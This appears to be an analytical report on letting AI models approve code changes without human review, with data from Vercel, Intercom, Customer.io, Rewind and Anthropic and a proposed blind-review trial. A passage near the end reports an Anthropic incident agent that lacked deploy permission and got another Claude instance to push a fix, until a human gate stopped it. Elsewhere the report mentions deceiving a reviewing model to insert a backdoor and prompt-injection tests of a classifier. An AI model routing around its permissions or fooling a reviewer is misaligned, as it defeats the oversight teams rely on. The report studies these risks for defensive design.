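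Formal requirements aside, a model reviewer can provide some of the protection that a second person does. It can catch honest mistakes, though fewer if it shares the authoring agent's blind spots. How well it guards against a malicious employee depends mainly on who controls it. If one developer runs both the authoring agent and the reviewer, that developer can change the reviewer's instructions until it approves, so the two agents amount to one party. If another team runs the reviewer and the developer can't alter its settings, the developer has to deceive the model or recruit someone who can change its settings.

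The 71 approvals at Bashi AI gave some protection of this kind, because the engineers whose changes needed approval didn't control the lead's sessions. An engineer who wanted to insert a backdoor would have had to get it past a reviewer that someone else had set up. However, a developer who asks a colleague to help with a backdoor risks being reported. A developer who tries to fool a model may face no such risk and can try again, unless the team logs rejected changes and a person reads the log.

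## What deployments report after merging without human review

Teams have to check what happened after a merge to learn whether the change worked, because the approval record doesn't show it. They usually count production incidents and reverts (changes they later undid). Vercel, Intercom, Customer.io and Rewind have each published such counts for changes that a model approved without a human reviewer. All four report good results, but they did the counting themselves and measured different outcomes over different periods.

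### Vercel's low-risk changes

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* covers one repository, which holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. The repository receives more than 400 changes a week, all of which used to need a person's approval. Now 58% merge without a human reviewer, and the average time from ready-for-review to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9 hours.

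A Gemini model reads each change's diff, title and description and labels the change high or low risk. High-risk changes, such as those to payments, security or infrastructure, always need human review. Low-risk ones, such as styling, tests, documentation and features that are still switched off, get automatic approval. Whatever the label, a person must review any change to 100 or more files or to files with designated owners.

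Vercel doesn't describe a separate step where a model checks low-risk changes for bugs, so its results are better evidence about risk routing than about how well a model reviews code. The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. The remaining 7% to 8% could merge unread unless they require an owner's approval.

Vercel first ran the classifier silently, then showed engineers its labels, and only then let it approve changes. It decided in advance to stop if the revert or rollback rate tripled, or if engineers turned against the system, but none of these happened. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes it merged without review, and two (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that engineers chose to have reviewed.

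Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but two reverts in 1,184 changes are too few to reveal one. Engineers may also have asked for review when they were less sure of a change, which would make the reviewed group riskier. The 58% figure is hard to reconcile with these counts. Only 57% of the low-risk changes skipped review, and the share of all changes must be lower because high-risk ones can't skip it. That figure may come from a later period.

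The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the classifier had labelled high risk and a person had approved. Human review of risky changes seemed to improve in some ways. The time to first review for large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have had more time, or they may have learned what to look for from the classifier's warnings. The share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

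### Intercom, Customer.io and Rewind

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company, which makes customer-service software, approves over 19% of its changes with no human reviewer. Separate agents check the description of the problem, whether the code matches it, and whether the code is safe and correct. The system doesn't approve large or complex changes and prompts engineers to split them. When Intercom tested the system on past changes, it flagged a one-line text edit. Staff assumed this was a false alarm until they saw that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

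In a pilot of over 100 changes, Intercom reverted none that its system approved. During the first four weeks of wider use, 497 changes written by Claude went into production without human approval, but Intercom doesn't say how many of them it reverted. The company also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell 35% while deployments doubled. That is a drop of about two thirds per deployment, but these figures cover all of Intercom's changes, most of which people approved.

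Customer.io, which sends automated messages for other businesses, lets a model approve over 60% of its changes. Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the system first grades a change's complexity by its size and the number of components it crosses. It raises the grade if the change touches a risky area such as permissions, and only then considers the tests and any plan for undoing the change. Good tests can therefore justify approving a complex change, but they don't lower its complexity grade.

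Over three months, the system approved more than 500 changes without a production incident. Their median merge time was 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours before the system existed. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the 3.5-hour figure covers all changes and the 33-minute figure covers only those the system approved. High-risk changes that it sent to people took about a day.

*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data. More than a dozen specialist reviewers examine each change, and an ordinary program turns their findings into a verdict. Staff checked every repository and listed the files that always need a human reviewer. If an agent wrote the change, a person must also press the merge button.

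Rewind ran the system for a week without letting its verdicts count, then let it approve changes. Over the trial week and the first live week, the system judged about 40% of changes fit for automatic approval, and Rewind linked no reverts or incidents to its approvals. Many of these changes were one-line updates to internal libraries whose own tests had already run. When people also reviewed a change that the system had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. This is weak evidence if reviewers approve nearly everything, because a system that chose changes at random would get 98% agreement from people who approve 98% of changes whatever they contain. Reviewers could also read the system's verdicts before deciding, since it posted them during the trial.

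When an author revises a change, Rewind's gate by default checks only whether the author has fixed the problems it found earlier, which costs about a tenth as much as a full review. It could therefore approve a fix that introduces a new defect.

### What Intercom's revert rates compare

Intercom's best-known result is a revert rate of 0.53% for backend code written by AI, against 5.39% for backend code written by humans. For frontend code, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. North correctly credits the lower backend rate to changes that AI wrote. The design company ZURB mistakenly credits it to changes that AI approved, though Intercom presents the figures as a look "beyond the approval pipeline itself".

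The confusion probably comes from a later sentence in Intercom's article, which describes the AI-authored code as "reviewed and approved through our automated pipeline". That can't be true of most of it, because agents drive over 93% of Intercom's changes and the system approves only about 19% without a person. Even if agents wrote all of those, people approved about 80% of the agents' changes. Unless these shares were very different when Intercom measured the revert rates, the rates mostly describe AI-written code that a person approved.

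They are also weak evidence that agents write better code. Humans may have written only about 7% of the changes, and those could be mostly urgent or unusual work that engineers didn't want to give to an agent.

### How much a clean record proves

As with RADAR's runbooks, three divided by the number of changes gives the rough 95% limit on the true rate when nothing has gone wrong. Here are the limits for the four deployments:

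| Deployment | Changes approved without a person | Reported outcome | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | 0.4% |
| Intercom's pilot | Just over 100 | No reverts | 3% |
| Customer.io | Just over 500 | No production incidents | 0.6% |
| Rewind's first live week | About 80 | No reverts or incidents | Nearly 4% |

The figure of 80 for Rewind is an estimate based on its roughly 40 changes a day, and the true number may be lower because the system wasn't live in every repository. Vercel's own limit is 0.6% because it used a more cautious formula.

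If Customer.io's true incident rate were 0.6%, it would expect three incidents in 500 changes but have a 5% chance of seeing none. Whether that is safe enough depends on the cost of an incident. If an incident would cost $10,000, 500 changes without one would justify skipping a $50 review, because the break-even rate is 1%. If an incident would cost $1 million, the team would need about 30,000 changes without one.

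Companies with clean records are also more likely to publish them. Suppose that 20 companies each let a model approve 500 changes, and that each change has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an incident. About seven of the companies would have no incidents and could truthfully report that. If only those seven published their results, readers would see 3,500 approvals and no incidents.

A clean record doesn't show that the model's review kept the changes safe, either. Before the experiment, Vercel reverted 1.7% of all changes in its repository, over four times the rate for low-risk changes that people reviewed during the experiment. Low-risk changes would therefore look safe whoever approved them, and the same selection of low-risk changes affects RADAR's results at Meta.

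Changes reviewed by people can also have a clean record. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in which Claude wrote the changes and Anthropic's engineers approved every one. Anthropic reports no customer-facing incidents or rollbacks, which is a longer clean record than any in the table.

### What reverts and incidents leave out

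Teams often fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and the revert rate leaves out these fixes. As agents make fixes easier, the rate could fall even if the code is no better. The rate also leaves out cases where a team switches off a faulty feature with its feature flag.

Some defects cause no visible failure. Bates describes a background job that needed only a user's ID and activity, but the developer passed it an object that also contained the user's name and email address. The code compiled and passed its tests, but it would have stored personal data in an outside service. Customer.io's system caught the problem. Otherwise, the job would have worked as intended, and a revert or an incident would have been unlikely until someone noticed the data.

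Other defects surface late. Vercel's low-risk category includes features that are switched off, so a bug in one of them can't affect customers until someone turns the feature on. If half of all serious defects surfaced within 30 days of a merge, at a steady rate, only about 15% would surface within a week. Rewind's clean first week would then be compatible with serious defects in about a quarter of the changes its system approved. The true share is almost certainly far lower, but one week of data isn't enough to establish that.

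The number of reverts can also rise while the share of changes reverted falls. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, merged changes more than doubled from June to September while the share reverted fell by over 40%, according to Help Net Security. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts rose by 20%. ITPro quotes Anthropic describing Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process", so the lower share may have other causes. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents at the company, which makes software for monitoring other software, grew roughly in line with the number of changes as AI came to write most of its code. The risk per change may have stayed the same, but the company had more incidents.

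### Incidents after a model's approval

None of the four companies reports an incident caused by a change that only a model had approved. The strength of this evidence depends on how well each company traces incidents to their causes. Vercel matched every rolled-back deployment to the change that triggered it. Rewind's system checks whether any change named in an incident report had a model's approval. Intercom and Customer.io don't explain how they would link an incident to a model-approved change.

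Intercom argues that human review doesn't guarantee safety because people had approved every product change that caused its past outages. We would expect this if people had approved nearly all of its changes, so it doesn't show that human approval is riskier than a model's. Intercom adds that most of its largest outages didn't come from product changes, so no reviewer could have prevented them.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigates incidents but has no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the change. If a model had been the only reviewer, the outcome would have depended on whether it noticed that the request came from an agent with no authority to deploy the fix.

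### A fairer test

A company could learn much more by building a controlled test into its gate:

1. When the model approves a change that would normally merge without a person, the system randomly assigns it either to merge as usual or to go to a human reviewer first.
2. The human reviewer doesn't know that the model has approved it. The system hides the verdict and mixes the change in with ordinary review work.
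3. The team also sends both the model and the human reviewers changes with known defects, and makes sure that these can't reach production.
4. The team follows every merged change for the same period, such as 90 days, and counts reverts, repairs, features switched off and incidents.

The team should compare changes by the group the system assigned them to, even if an engineer later asks for a review. Otherwise, engineers' requests could move the riskier changes into the reviewed group, as may have happened at Vercel.

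Suppose people review 1,000 of the model's approvals and find a serious defect in three. They also catch 30 of 50 planted defects, or 60%. An estimated 3/0.6 = 5 of the 1,000 changes are then defective, or 0.5%. With only three findings, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 1.5%, but the estimate is still more informative than a count of incidents.

The three findings suggest that human review prevents a serious defect in 0.3% of these changes. If an escaped defect costs $10,000, the average review saves $30, which is less than the $50 it costs. If a defect costs $1 million, the average review saves $3,000 and is worth its cost. These estimates may overstate the benefit of human review, because reviewers may read more carefully if they suspect a test.

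A company comparing incident rates needs about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. A repository with 400 changes a week would take more than half a year to supply them, even if every change were eligible. Blind review and planted defects can give a useful answer much sooner.

According to Clinton, people at Anthropic review a sample of automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes. New reviewing models start by posting comments for human approval, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Clinton doesn't publish the results. Estimating an overall defect rate from a weighted sample also requires correcting for the weights. If people check 10% of risky approvals and 1% of the others, each defect found among the risky approvals represents about ten, and each one found among the others represents about 100.

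Rewind tested a simulated version of its system on about 3,000 past changes and looked for cases where the system disagreed with the people who had shipped them. Before every deployment, Vercel tests its classifier with three kinds of attack that insert instructions into the prompt, and the classifier must resist all of them. None of these companies describes random assignment or blind human review.

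Anthropic also checked its automated reviews against the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that the reviews would have caught about a third of them. A company therefore also needs ways to limit the damage from bugs that get merged.

### Limiting the damage from a false approval

For many defects, the loss is roughly

share of users exposed × time until the team undoes the change × harm per hour if everyone is exposed

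Suppose a defect would do $10,000 of harm an hour if it reached every user. If the team releases the change to everyone and takes four hours to undo it, the loss is $40,000. If the team first releases it to 5% of users and undoes it after half an hour, the loss is $250.

A staged release reduces the first term. During the claude.ai project, Anthropic released the riskiest changes to its own employees first and put other risky changes behind flags. It added nearly 200 flags in two weeks and removed over half of them by the end. But a small first stage can miss rare faults. If a company has 100,000 users and a fault affects one in 10,000, a first stage of 5% of users has about a 61% chance of including no one affected.

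Fast detection and reverts limit the harm from a faulty change. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. At Intercom, a merged change takes 12 minutes on average to reach production, and a revert may take about as long if it follows the same route. Honeycomb releases changes in scheduled batches, which limits how long an incident lasts, and uses flags to turn off one faulty change without undoing the whole batch.

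A delay before the merge, like the one in RADAR, can prevent the loss altogether, but only if a person or another check examines the change in the meantime.

None of these safeguards can fully undo a leak of personal data or the deletion of a customer's only backup. Even a small change can do sudden damage. North's example is a 12-line database edit that adds an index to a table with 50 million rows, which could lock the table and take the service down. Before letting a model approve a change alone, a team should therefore consider whether it could reverse the effects, as well as how likely the change is to fail.

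### Anthropic's tests after the merge

Anthropic has moved much of its protection to the period between merge and deployment. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* summarises the company's October 2026 account. Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Git, the standard system for storing and combining code, could no longer handle the volume, so Anthropic built a replacement called Scion. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* quotes the company as saying that seven people built it and completed the move in five months.

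Many teams use a merge queue, which tests each change together with those ahead of it and merges them in order. At 30,000 changes a day, a new one arrives about every three seconds, so about 200 more arrive during a ten-minute test run. According to @IT, Anthropic found that a queue that locks the whole repository doesn't work at this scale. It now focuses on automated tests after the merge and before deployment, and Claude repairs the conflicts that result.

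Under this arrangement, a change in the main branch isn't necessarily ready for customers. A false approval doesn't harm them if later tests catch the defect before deployment. But running the same tests after the merge instead of before it doesn't catch more defects, so a missing permission check that nobody has written a test for will still pass.

Testing later also creates work within the company. Other agents can build on the faulty code before the tests fail, which makes it harder to remove. The team must then find the change responsible. Repeatedly halving a batch of 200 changes and retesting will identify it in about eight runs, provided the test is reliable and only one change causes the failure.
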